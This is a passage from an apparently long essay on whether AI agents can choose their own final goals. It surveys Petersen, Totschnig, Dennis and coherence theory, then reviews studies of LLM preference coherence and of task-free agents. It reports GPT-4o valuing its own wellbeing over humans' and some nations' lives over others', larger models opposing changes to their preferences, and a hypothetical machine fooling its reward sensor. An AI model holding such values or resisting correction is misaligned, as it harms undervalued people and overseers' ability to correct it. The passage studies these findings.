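| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Harvard scores higher if research matters most, and Columbia does if culture matters most. With equal weights, Columbia is just ahead, although Harvard is better on two of the three criteria. The real Raiffa later said that he and his wife had scored and weighed ten objectives. They then committed to the decision in every way except formally and waited a week to see how well they slept.

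Petersen thinks people agonise over such choices because some ways of balancing their goals really are better than others, and they don't know which. The agonising is weak evidence for this, because people might agonise just as much if they only wished there were a best answer. The woman choosing between her Fabergé egg and her wedding album might lose sleep even though neither option is better by her preferences. The Raiffas' week of waiting is more helpful. If they had slept badly, they could have changed the weights, but they would only have learned something about how much they cared about each objective.

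Thagard and Millgram's program shows how an agent could have a reason to adopt a new goal, though it does not explain where new goals come from. An academic who feels torn between teaching and research might decide to write a book based on a course. The new goal supports both of the old ones, so adopting it makes the whole set more coherent. A goal can also grow out of something the agent is already doing. Someone who likes running every day may adopt the goal of finishing a marathon, which gives the daily runs a new purpose.

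Petersen proposes that designers use this kind of reasoning deliberately. They would give a machine several simple goals and leave it to work out the complex goal that best fits them all. If a machine is rewarded only for the sight of a large pile of paperclips, it can tape a photograph of one over its camera. If it is also rewarded for the feel of wire and the sound of clips landing on the pile, cheating gets harder, and it becomes more plausible that the machine is really after paperclips. To give a machine the goal of human happiness, the designers might reward it for signs such as smiles, laughter, contented sighs and the absence of coercion. They would hope it came to see happiness as the one thing behind most of these signs.

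Petersen thinks evolution did something similar to people. Eating, sex and caring for children are all rewarding, and on average these rewards lead people to reproduce. Yet people who reflect on what they find rewarding may conclude that they want something more like happiness, and some choose to have no children. If this is right, an agent can reason its way from goals it didn't choose to one that the process behind them never favoured, which should worry a designer. Petersen admits that finding the right mixture of simple goals would be very difficult, and that with a superintelligence there would probably be only one attempt.

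An agent might not find the most coherent set of goals even if all its weights were settled. With 100 elements, there are more than 10³⁰ ways to divide them into accepted and rejected. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always find the best division unless P = NP, which is an open question in computer science. Good approximations exist, including one that guarantees about 88% of the highest possible score. But Blokpoel and van Rooij warn that a division can score almost as well as the best one and still give very different verdicts. In the staples example with K's extra point and the original weights, the best division scores 8, and one with the opposite answer about staples scores 7. Two agents that started with identical priorities might therefore end up with different final goals only because their searches stopped at different divisions.

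### When the agent's picture of the world changes

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) also denies that goals and beliefs are separate. He says the finality argument presupposes that an agent can learn any amount about the world without affecting what it ultimately wants. He argues that a goal's meaning and apparent validity both depend on how the agent understands the world.

Petersen had allowed that a machine might have nothing left to interpret if its designers described a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, with exact tolerances and no mention of paper. Totschnig thinks that the meaning of even this goal could change. The size has to be given in some unit, such as the metre, which is defined as the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. This definition relies on the concepts of light, vacuum and second, which in turn depend on a good deal of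 physics. If that physics turned out to be confused, the machine would have to reinterpret its goal or give it up.

Chemists once believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. An old instruction to collect phlogiston would give us the same trouble. We could take the word in its original sense and conclude that the task is impossible, or we could ask what the people who gave the instruction would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry. Totschnig compares this choice to the long dispute over how to read a political constitution.

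Defenders of the finality argument can reply that the goal stays the same in name and the machine is only finding out what it means. Totschnig answers that this would give the designers no real control, because nobody can predict how a far more intelligent machine will come to see the world. For practical purposes, he says, the machine would decide for itself what its goal was.

This argument is much more convincing for a goal like "serve humanity" than for one defined by a precisely described piece of wire. Physicists have redefined the metre without noticeably changing its length, and a better theory of matter would probably still pick out nearly the same pieces of wire. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that can't rethink what a paperclip is, but she doubts that this proves no such machine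 could exist.

Totschnig considers his argument about validity incontrovertible. A machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle stands behind it, and that a goal with nothing behind it is moot. So it would not pursue just any goal its designers gave it, but only one that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised. What those values would be depends on where values come from, and Totschnig considers four positions:

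- On the objectivist position, the machine would find values in the world.
- On the Kantian position, it would find them through its own faculty of reason.
- On the evolutionary position, they would come from the process that formed it.
- On the subjectivist position, they would come from its own will.

He expects the machine to change its original goal under all four positions. This is plausible for the first two, since either the world or reason might give it grounds for caring about something other than paperclips. It is harder to see why the machine would change under the subjectivist position. If its values come from its own will, and it wills paperclips, it already has a value that supports its goal. The evolutionary position has a similar difficulty if the process that formed the machine was training it to make paperclips.

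A more general objection is that an agent can know a goal lacks justification and want it no less. A stamp collector may be sure that there is no good reason to complete a set and still badly want the missing stamp. On Hume's thesis, the belief that a goal is groundless changes an agent's plans only if the agent wants its goals to have grounds. If the machine wants this, that want is the standard by which it gives up paperclips, and the first half of Hume's dilemma applies. If it doesn't, it can accept everything Totschnig says about goals and go on making paperclips.

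Totschnig could reply that an agent that really sees its goal as unjustified will lose some of its desire to pursue it. This reply needs a general version of a claim made in the debate about morality. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) discusses the view that a superintelligence would have to have morally adequate goals if moral realism and moral internalism are both true. Moral realism holds that there are moral facts, and moral internalism holds that judging that one ought to do something brings at least some motivation to do it. Totschnig needs something like internalism about reasons in general. His argument is therefore open to serious dispute, because philosophers disagree about internalism even for morality, and a little motivation might not outweigh a strong desire for paperclips.

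Dennis agrees that machines may well change their utility functions, but thinks this could happen in more ordinary ways. A perfect model of the world would be as complex as the world itself, so every agent works with an imperfect one and might change its function by accident, even if it would never do so knowingly. Practical systems also don't always maximise. They may settle for a good enough action when time is short, or prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected score, and such a system might sometimes change its function on purpose. These are good reasons not to rely on the finality argument as a prediction. But an accidental change is arbitrary, so it isn't an example of an agent choosing a final goal for a reason.

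She also questions whether an agent must be able to change its utility function to be fully autonomous. A machine might rank the goal of serving humanity above the goal of making paperclips, and switch to making something more useful once the world has enough paperclips. Totschnig would probably object that the top goal is still fixed. Dennis replies that many people would call the machine fully autonomous if they watched it at work. The machine chooses freely among its lower goals, but these are only instrumental. It can choose a final goal only if "serve humanity" is vague enough to need interpretation, as "make paperclips" was.

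All of Totschnig's four positions assume that the machine acquires its values for itself, but Dennis points out that designers might supply them instead. Engineers have already designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which can veto a target if attacking it would break the laws of war. The governor can't give the weapon a new goal, but Dennis sees no reason in principle why built-in values couldn't also be used to select goals. If so, a machine could be both fully autonomous and friendly to humans, provided its designers could state their values accurately. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's model, the designers would decide which elements are favored at the start, and the machine would reason from there.

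## Coherence and self-set goals in current AI systems

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text from large amounts of human writing, and their developers then train them to follow instructions. Nobody writes a utility function into them, but researchers can test whether a model's choices fit one. They can also leave a model without a task and see whether it sets its own goals. Both kinds of experiment help to show whether anything like the paperclip agent that settled on its goal after long deliberation exists yet, since that agent would have both coherent preferences and self-chosen goals.

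Researchers use "coherence" to mean different things, which is partly why their results seem contradictory at first. It can mean that a model's preferences are consistent with one another, that they change sensibly when an option gets better or worse, or just that the model behaves similarly each time.

### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The outcomes came from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Because the order of the options can affect the answer, the researchers asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

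They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these frequencies. An ordinary utility function can't do this, because an agent that follows one always picks the outcome with the higher number, while a model might pick it only 84% of the time. So they used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

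P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1, the property rights have an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

A model counts as coherent on this test if one set of utilities predicts its choices well, including choices the researchers held back when fitting the utilities. The predictions got more accurate as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how often a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle. An agent that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, while the estimate for the largest models was below 1%.

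The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require more than avoiding preference cycles, so the researchers also tested gambles. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

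The evidence on completeness is weaker. Larger models gave more decisive answers, which Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign that the models' preferences had fewer gaps. But a forced choice hides gaps. If the woman with no preference between her Fabergé egg and her wedding album had to answer "A" or "B", she might give the same answer each time out of habit. To find the gap, someone would have to add a dollar to one option and ask her again.

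### What the models valued

The same method can compare how much a model values different people's lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a·ln(N) + b, where U(N) is the utility of N lives. Suppose, as an invented example, that the curve is ln(N) + 2.3 for Japan and ln(N) for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, the same as about ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

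Mazeika and colleagues found roughly this exchange rate in OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model also valued lives in the United States less than those in China, and those in China less than those in Pakistan. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The researchers judged these values undesirable, along with a political bias that most of the models shared. They noted that GPT-4o might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

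More reassuringly, larger models generally placed less value on gaining power by force. But they were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had changed, especially strongly held ones, as the finality argument predicts. Stating a preference in a questionnaire is different from acting on it, however, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

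Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that to trust another agent, we must be confident that its values are both reasonable, meaning acceptable in a pluralistic society, and coherent. If an agent's choices in one situation don't help us predict its choices in another, we can't rely on it, even if each choice so far has been fine.

If a babysitter has made acceptable decisions every time you watched, but you can see no pattern in them, you have little idea what to expect tonight. A babysitter who consistently cares ten times as much about your child as about your neighbour's is predictable, but your neighbour should still not hire him. GPT-4o resembles the second babysitter if its exchange rates are real preferences. Its coherence would then make matters worse for the people it undervalues, because it would undervalue them in every decision.

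Training can apparently change what a model values. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in scenarios the training had not covered.

### Whether a model works for what it ranks highly

Whether these rankings are anything like desires is a separate question. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models. The utilities again predicted choices left out of the fitting well, with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly.

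Each model did writing tasks, such as an essay or a translation, as competition entries. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. A panel of other models compared the two entries without seeing the offers. The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, about what chance would produce.

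The models could have done better work. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, their entries won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written without the urging. Some offers also affected the quality of their work. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written with no sponsor.

For a constructivist about utility, the fitted numbers still correctly summarize how the models answer such questions. The result is harder to explain for a realist, who takes utility to be the strength of a desire, because someone who strongly desires an outcome will usually make some effort to get it. The models might have doubted that the sponsor existed, in which case even a real desire would have given them little reason to try harder. But even then, the experiment gives the realist no evidence that the models have these desires.

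Other work also suggests that the rankings depend on how and where people ask for them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences among countries shifted with the setting the models were working in. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study that found only moderate coherence in the preferences models revealed through their choices, rather than those they stated. The finding that models answer questionnaires coherently has held up, but it may not tell us much about what they will do elsewhere.

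### Seven versions of the same outcome

Ajayi and colleagues object that it is easy to find a utility function that fits a fixed set of choices. They wanted to know whether a model's preferences would still make sense if they varied the feature that made an option attractive. If someone prefers a holiday by the sea to a new bicycle, she should normally still prefer the holiday when the hotel gets better.

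The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a model write three worse and three better versions of each, forming seven-tier "ladders" with the original in the middle. A ladder about a generator, for example, might run from a very poor one to an excellent one. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and another model. They then asked each tested model to compare every tier with the same 30 unrelated statements, repeating each comparison 20 times, ten in each order, for a total of 420,000 questions per model.

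For each ladder and comparison statement, this produces seven win rates. Suppose that a model chooses the generator over a certain rival this many times out of 20:

| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve that passes | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Curve that fails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The main test, strict monotonicity, requires that the win rate never falls as the tier rises. The lower curve fails because the model chose the tier 5 generator 9 times and the worse tier 4 generator 10 times. A model's score is the percentage of its 3,000 curves that pass.

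The average score across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. The most detailed results are for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that comes in three sizes, of which Nano is the smallest. Ajayi and colleagues ran each size with and without "reasoning", in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers. The table also includes two less strict measures. One is how closely the seven win rates fit a curve that never reverses direction, where 1 is a perfect fit. The other is how often the individual answers show a statistically significant trend across the tiers.

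| Model | Reasoning | Strict monotonicity | Fit to a one-way curve (R²) | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | off | 25.3% | 0.853 | 86.1% |
| Nano | on | 58.2% | 0.928 | 76.8% |
| Mini | off | 54.1% | 0.932 | 82.3% |
| Mini | on | 74.3% | 0.962 | 70.0% |
| Standard | off | 41.3% | 0.880 | 77.2% |
| Standard | on | 58.6% | 0.914 | 66.3% |

Reasoning raised the strict score at every size, and Nano with reasoning did better than the standard model without it. Larger models did not consistently score higher, since Mini beat the standard model both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply emerge as models get larger, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had claimed. Reasoning does not help every model, though. GLM-4.5, from another developer, scored 79.5% without it and 70.7% with it.

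By the less strict measures, the models were far from choosing at random. Across all configurations, the average fit was 0.932, and 77.2% of curves had a significant trend. For about 95% of the ladders, knowing the tier also helped predict held-out choices. Models usually respond when an outcome improves, but often get the fine ordering wrong.

Some of the failures could be due to chance. If a model's true win rates are 50% at one tier and 55% at the next, and each is measured with 20 independent trials, the better tier will win less often nearly a third of the time. This can happen at any of the six steps in each curve. But Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible, and they report that most win rates were near 0% or 100%, where chance matters less. They also acknowledge that a model may be unable to tell some neighbouring tiers apart. Running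 a simulated agent with perfectly coherent but slightly noisy preferences through the same test would give a fairer standard than a perfect score.

A curve can also fail without containing a preference cycle. Suppose a model chooses tier 4 over a rival 18 times out of 20 and tier 5 over the same rival 16 times. It fails the test, but it prefers both tiers to the rival, so its preferences can still be transitive. If the figures were 12 and 8, it would prefer tier 4 to the rival and the rival to tier 5. That would be a cycle if it also preferred tier 5 to tier 4, as the models almost always did when they compared tiers directly. This is one reason a strict score of 59% doesn't contradict a cycle rate below 1%. Another is that three outcomes picked at random from a list of 500 will rarely include two that are nearly the same.

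A model can also pass without being sensitive to quality. If the rival is so attractive that the model rejects all seven generators every time, the win rate stays at 0 and so never falls. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest strict score, 80.1% with reasoning, but its average win rates hardly rose with the tiers, and only 58.0% of its curves had a significant trend. The same effect may partly explain why reasoning raised GPT-5.4's strict scores while making significant trends less common.

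The direction of the ladders depends on a judgement about what is better. An agent that preferred bad generators would fail nearly every curve that wasn't flat, even if its preferences were perfectly consistent. This is not a serious problem for Ajayi and colleagues' results, because the models agreed with the order of the tiers in 97.3% of direct comparisons. The standard they failed to meet seemed to match their own preferences. Testing an agent with more unusual preferences would require ladders based on those preferences.

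Scores were lowest for outcomes about religion and personal freedom, and highest for outcomes about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the texts they learned from. This is plausible but rests on very few examples, since the 100 ladders include one about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

### Steady errors and erratic errors

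Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something different again. They wanted to know whether highly capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, in a way that serves no goal. They gave models the same task many times and divided the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

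Here are two invented models that have each answered a question four times. The right answer is 100.

| Model | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 108, 108, 112, 112 | 110 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 4/104 ≈ 4% |
| Erratic | 91, 91, 111, 111 | 101 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 100/101 ≈ 99% |

The models are about equally inaccurate, but the steady one makes nearly the same mistake every time. The incoherent share of a model's error doesn't measure how large the errors are. If the correct answer is 100, a model that answered 99 half the time and 101 the other half would be much more accurate than either of these, yet its error would be 100% incoherent.

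Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this formula to science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the incoherent share of its error. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more incoherent, though about as accurate as the short ones.

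The effect of model size on incoherence depended on the difficulty of the question. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The incoherent share of their errors fell with size on easy questions but tended to stay the same or rise on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it reliably.

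One way to reduce the scatter is to average several independent answers, which divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. If the erratic model in the table averaged four such answers each time, its variance would fall from 100 to 25. But an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

Erratic error and cyclic preference can each occur without the other. A beginner at darts may have perfectly transitive preferences about where the dart lands, with the bullseye first, but her throws go everywhere, so her error is mostly variance. The victim of the money pump, however, could pay for C, then B, then A in exactly the same way every time. If its owner wanted it to keep its money, its error would be pure bias, and it would count as fully coherent on this measure despite its cyclic preferences.

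Bias also depends on a target that the researchers choose. A paperclip maximiser would be consistently wrong when judged by what its programmers wanted, even though it might make no errors when judged by the number of paperclips.

Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. Their results support the prediction of inconsistency. It is harder to show from inconsistent failures that a system lacks a stable goal, because a darts player can have one and still miss inconsistently. They also point out that their tasks had well-defined targets. If developers train a model towards the wrong target, better training could remove most of the other errors and leave the steady pursuit of that target as the main problem.

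### Agents without a task

Researchers set the questions or tasks in all of these tests. In other experiments, researchers have tried letting the agent choose. An agent here is a language model that a program runs repeatedly, with tools for acting and files for keeping notes.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models three times each, with ten cycles per run. The prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, and it ended each cycle with a private note to itself.

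Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent took on a project. One agent read about how ants find food, invented an algorithm with "negative pheromones" that mark bad routes, and wrote a program to test it, although it could not run the program. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One predicted what it would do first in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the other seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy in all three of its runs. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep going after its session ended.

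The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) had less freedom, because its instructions were to propose a task for itself whenever the user didn't supply one. It ran on a small model, Qwen3-4B. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for recognising square numbers. When it didn't record that it had finished a task, it often set itself the same one again. Nachkov and colleagues don't report the number of runs.

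Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave an agent called Eko a body on a small simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They ran 13 copies of the agent for 30 hours each, using Claude Opus 4.7. Every hour the island reset and the agent lost everything except its files. The agent had no score or assigned goal.

The agents climbed hills, built towers and laid out pictures on the ground. One used the ring as a basketball hoop and set up cubes as bowling pins. Another made a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. Eight found a way to the highest point on the island. Six discovered that they could throw a block much higher mid-jump, which the researchers hadn't known was possible.

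The agents also learned from experience. Those with 30 hours of notes averaged 10.3 objects when given an hour to get as many as possible onto the highest point, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. But some of the notes were wrong. One agent had recorded that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a raised platform.

A larger and newer experiment, *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), gives a very different impression. It placed ten mostly small or older models in simulated public offices, with files on matters such as a city budget or hospital staffing. Three quarters of the 2,400 runs used an open-ended prompt, such as "Do what you want." The models opened the files in nearly all of these runs, but in 80.3% they wrote nothing and kept going until they ran out of turns or time. Only 18.7% of the open-ended runs produced a document or a self-chosen task. When the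 prompt asked for a summary of the files, 86.0% of runs produced something.

### How far prompts and training chose the goals

The agents in these experiments had no assigned task, but the researchers prompted them to stay active. Szeider told the agent that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. Cloos and colleagues gave Eko a file describing it as naturally curious and easily bored. Whenever Eko stopped, it received an automatic message to carry on doing whatever it wanted. An agent that builds a tower under these conditions may be following instructions to keep busy.

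Szeider's experiment and the simulated offices both included Claude Sonnet 4. It investigated itself or wrote philosophy in all three of Szeider's runs, but produced something in only 32.2% of its open-ended office runs. The comparison is rough, because Szeider counted reflection as an activity, while Kozachek and Srivastava looked for documents and tasks. Still, it suggests that the setting strongly affects whether a model appears to have projects of its own. The setting also complicates the results of *OpenLife* (2026), which followed six agents over a long deployment. The agents started more activity themselves over time, but only after changes that included a new framing of their situation.

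Cloos and colleagues tested how the persona they gave their agents affected behavior. They ran five more agents without the file about curiosity and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 did far less, even with the full persona. So the persona was apparently neither necessary for Claude to play nor enough to make the other models play as much.

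Five runs is a small number, though, and the shorter version still contained some encouragement. The template for the agents' notes included instructions to mark untested ideas as hypotheses and to write down what would confirm or refute them, which may be one reason the agents did so many experiments. The island also lent itself to some activities more than others, since it had loose cubes and a rock that produced more cubes when thrown hard enough.

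Differences between models given the same prompt suggest that training influences what they choose to do. In the office experiment, the share of open-ended runs that produced something ranged from 0% for one model to 90% for another, although most of the busiest model's files were empty boilerplate. Nachkov and colleagues attribute their agent's calculators and number checkers to how common such exercises are in its training data. Szeider likewise thinks that training on human writing is the most plausible explanation of the patterns in his runs. According to *Look Before You Leap* (2026), openly released models explore little without instructions, and training that rewards success at tasks can make models worse at exploring.

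Whether an agent chose its own goals depends on whether it adopted or revised a final goal by deliberating about it, not on where these inclinations came from. People also get their first inclinations from somewhere, and in Thagard and Verbeurgt's model of coherence, every deliberation starts from elements the agent already favours. Most of the reported behaviour doesn't show agents deliberating about final goals. An agent that decides to go bowling has picked an activity, perhaps for variety, to satisfy the prompt, or for no further purpose.

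One episode on the island comes closer. An agent had announced a record of fifty juggling cycles. When it later checked the timings, it realised it had been grabbing the cube again before it could fly, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. This resembles the machine that has to decide whether staples count as paperclips. The agent had a vague goal and chose a definition of success that made the goal harder to reach. An agent that only wanted a high score would have had no reason to do that. But the juggling agent's idea of juggling presumably came from human writing, and it revised the rules of one game without asking whether juggling was worth doing.

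None of these experiments tested whether an agent's self-set goals were coherent with one another, and the coherence tests all used outcomes written by researchers. A study could combine the two kinds of test by building ladders from an agent's own projects. For an agent that spends its time building towers, the tiers could be towers of different heights, and the rivals could be its other chosen projects.

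## Whether coherent goals are thereby rational goals

Suppose an agent did well on a test like that. It spends its time building towers, reliably prefers higher towers to lower ones, and its tower-building fits with everything else it wants. Does this coherence give it a reason to build towers?

An agent that has made towers its goal might seem to have reason to build them simply because it has that goal. Similarly, a woman who has taken up the cello has a reason to buy strings that her neighbour, who hasn't, lacks, and her decision seems to have created that reason. If decisions can create reasons, an agent that chooses its own goals will always have reason to pursue them.

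### Reasons made by deciding

Philosophers call the problem with this idea bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of lifting yourself off the ground by your own bootstraps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Suppose that this rule holds:

If you intend an end and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, you ought to intend the means.

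It follows that the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival. But deciding to cling to power can hardly be enough to make it true that he ought to commit murder. By the same rule, the paperclip machine could make it true that it ought to melt down the nearest city just by settling on paperclips as its goal.

The philosopher John Broome avoids this result by taking the wide-scope view, which came up in the case of Marian's wall. Let E stand for intending the end, B for believing that the means is necessary, and M for intending the means. There are then two ways to state the rule:

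- Narrow scope: if E and B, then you ought to M.
- Wide scope: you ought to make it the case that, if E and B, then M.

On the wide-scope version, the ruler ought to avoid combining E and B with a failure to M. He can do this by planning the murder, giving up his intention to stay in power, or revising his belief that he has to kill anyone. So it no longer follows that he ought to plan the murder.

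This also means the ruler can't use the requirement to justify staying in power, because he would meet it equally well by resigning. The paperclip machine meets it by building factories but would also have met it by losing interest in paperclips, so the requirement can't help the machine decide whether paperclips are worth making.

Joseph Raz thought that Broome had not escaped the problem. *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (Raz 2005) relies on the principle that people have reason to do whatever brings them into line with the reasons they already have. If the ruler has reason to avoid the clash in his attitudes, and planning the murder is one way to avoid it, then he has some reason to plan the murder.

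Broome offers a counterexample to this principle. You have reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and you could do so by eating the meal in front of you or by killing yourself. Broome thinks you obviously don't have even a weak reason to kill yourself. Raz replies that strong reasons against an act don't show that there is no reason for it. Mentioning such a reason may sound wrong only because it is so heavily outweighed. He doubts it would still be clear that avoiding hunger is no reason for suicide if someone's only reason to stay alive were to water a flower this evening.

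The ruler's goal gains no support, whoever is right. Raz points out that the reason to avoid the clash is also a reason to give up the goal, and a reason that counts equally for keeping and dropping a goal can't show that it is worth having. By the time Raz wrote, Broome had also withdrawn the claim that people ought to meet this requirement. He still held that rationality requires them to meet it, which leaves open whether they have any reason to.

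On Raz's view, having a goal never provides a reason to pursue it. A cellist, for example, has reason to buy strings because playing the cello is worth doing and she needs strings to do it. If playing were worthless, her decision to take it up would not make it worth doing.

A decision might matter in one kind of case, when the options are equally good. Suppose you ought to take a can of beans, and there are two equally good cans on the shelf. You have no more reason to take the left one than the right one, but on one proposal, intending to take the left one gives you more reason to take it. In the same way, an agent that had to choose between two equally worthwhile final goals might gain a reason to pursue the one it chose. Broome and others reject even this proposal. If it were right, it would only help an agent whose options were already good, since choosing one of two equally deadly poisons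 doesn't make it worth drinking.

### Does anyone have reason to be coherent?

If a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that this requires intending to kill his rival, but doesn't intend to kill him, he seems to have made a mistake. Philosophers largely agree on this but disagree about what the mistake is.

This mistake is less common than it sounds. A dentist may believe that she can't remove a tooth without causing pain, yet not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether she intends it or not. A student who has just started a doctorate doesn't have to intend today to hand in the final paperwork. Raz gives the example of a smoker who believes he can quit only by stopping all at once and is still working up the nerve. A person's attitudes conflict in the relevant way only if he believes he has to intend the means now.

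Niko Kolodny doubts that anyone has reason to be coherent for its own sake. Reasons for a belief are usually evidence that it is true, while reasons for an intention concern what is good about the action. A reason to keep beliefs and intentions consistent with each other would have to be both kinds at once, and it is hard to see what such a reason could be. It is also unclear whether coherent people more often do what they have reason to do. The ruler can become coherent by resigning or by planning a murder, and planning the murder takes him further from what he has reason to do.

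Kolodny argues that incoherence seems like a fault because, when we criticise someone for it, we are pointing out what he already thinks. The ruler believes, or would believe on reflection, that he has reason to change one of his attitudes. That belief may be false, so coherence only appears to have authority over him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a difficult case for this account. A woman intends to kill her boss, although she knows she ought to give up the idea. She then decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is a necessary step. This decision makes her plan more coherent, but Kolodny can't say that she is at least following her own opinion about what she ought to do, because she has gone against it.

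Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord argue that whenever someone's attitudes clash in this way, he is at fault because he has decisive reasons against at least one of them. Suppose a madman intends to start a world war and believes that to do so he must intend to launch a missile, but refuses to form that intention. His mistake is intending to start the war, which he ought not to intend. If he later decides to launch the missile, his attitudes no longer clash, but he has two intentions he ought not to have instead of one.

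It is hard to show that every clash involves such an attitude. Someone might intend to take the left can of beans, believe that this requires intending to reach to the left, and yet not intend to reach. Intending to take the left can is fine, and so is not intending to reach for it, since the right can is just as good, so the problem seems to lie only in the combination.

Cases like this support philosophers such as Alex Worsnip, who treats coherence as a standard in its own right. Worsnip argues that we have reason to treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits when we deliberate, because it is fitting to deliberate that way. Others point to what an incoherent person loses. Jonathan Way notes that someone who intends an end uses attention to monitor progress and watch for opportunities, and wastes this effort if she won't take the means to it. Michael Bratman thinks that people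 have reason to govern themselves, and that they fail to do so whenever they are incoherent.

Bratman's proposal seems especially well suited to an agent that sets its own goals, since such an agent governs itself to an unusual degree. But self-government may be valuable without making all of an agent's goals worth pursuing. A ruler who coolly plans a murder governs himself, just as he would if he decided to resign.

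*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* takes a middle position, defending structural rationality but denying that fitting means to ends is a basic part of it. If I knock before entering your room because I respect your privacy, knocking is what respecting your privacy involves here, not a means of increasing the amount of respected privacy in the world. On this account, a person's intentions hold together because they are connected to things she values. This gives a richer picture of a well-ordered mind, but a person could reason flawlessly in this way from a mistaken view of what is valuable.

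### When conflicting desires fit the facts

Coherence might be necessary for goals to be rational, even if it isn't sufficient. However, Feldman and Hazlett argue in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* that removing a conflict can be a mistake. If they are right, the self-directed paperclip machine may have made a mistake when it dropped or adjusted the initial inclinations that conflicted, even though doing so seems like progress.

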